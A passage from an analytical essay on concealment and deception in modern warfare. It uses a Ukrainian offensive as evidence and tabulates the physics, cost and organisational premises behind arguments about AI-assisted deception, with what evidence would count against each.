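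Open-source analysts and Russian bloggers had followed the attacks for months, so Ukraine had not hidden the offensive itself. The Russians apparently misjudged where the main attack would come, which supports the distinction between seeing an operation and understanding it. But the Ukrainians also moved in small groups, approached through ravines and attacked the drone crews first, so they evidently considered it dangerous to be seen.

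The operation is weaker evidence about AI. The published accounts describe how commanders were deceived but mention neither deceived classifiers nor software that planned the deception, so they cannot show whether a fog of war machine would work. The role of jamming supports Kunertova's emphasis on the electromagnetic spectrum, though explosives also helped blind the Russians.

### What would count against each argument

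The arguments combine premises about physics, cost and organisation, which call for different evidence:

| Premise | Type | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every moving force leaves signals that some sensor can record | Physics | A large force moves through a well-watched area, and later searches of the recordings find no trace of it |
| Searchers can afford constant observation | Cost | Opponents regularly destroy or jam drones faster than searchers can replace them |
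| Decoys can match real targets in all the data a searcher collects | Physics | Searchers using several sensors keep telling them apart, even after the deceivers improve the decoys |
| Creating a false target costs less than checking it | Cost | Cheap drones inspect suspected targets faster than deceivers can set up new ones |
| Staffs can coordinate a convincing false picture | Organisation | Real units repeatedly give the plan away, even when software has prepared it |
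| The faster learner wins | Organisation | The same trick works for years against an opponent that knows about it and adapts quickly |
| Familiar security measures can manage the threats to AI | Organisation | Opponents repeatedly fool well-protected systems without entering their networks |
| Control of the spectrum decides the outcome | Physics and cost | Drones without radio links keep finding the right targets under heavy jamming |

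In Ukraine, the corps reported suppressing Russian drones on a large scale, which is some evidence against the claim that observation is constant. The report covers only one part of the front over a few months. Russia could restore its coverage by sending more drones and crews, which would make hiding harder even if the physics of detection stayed the same.
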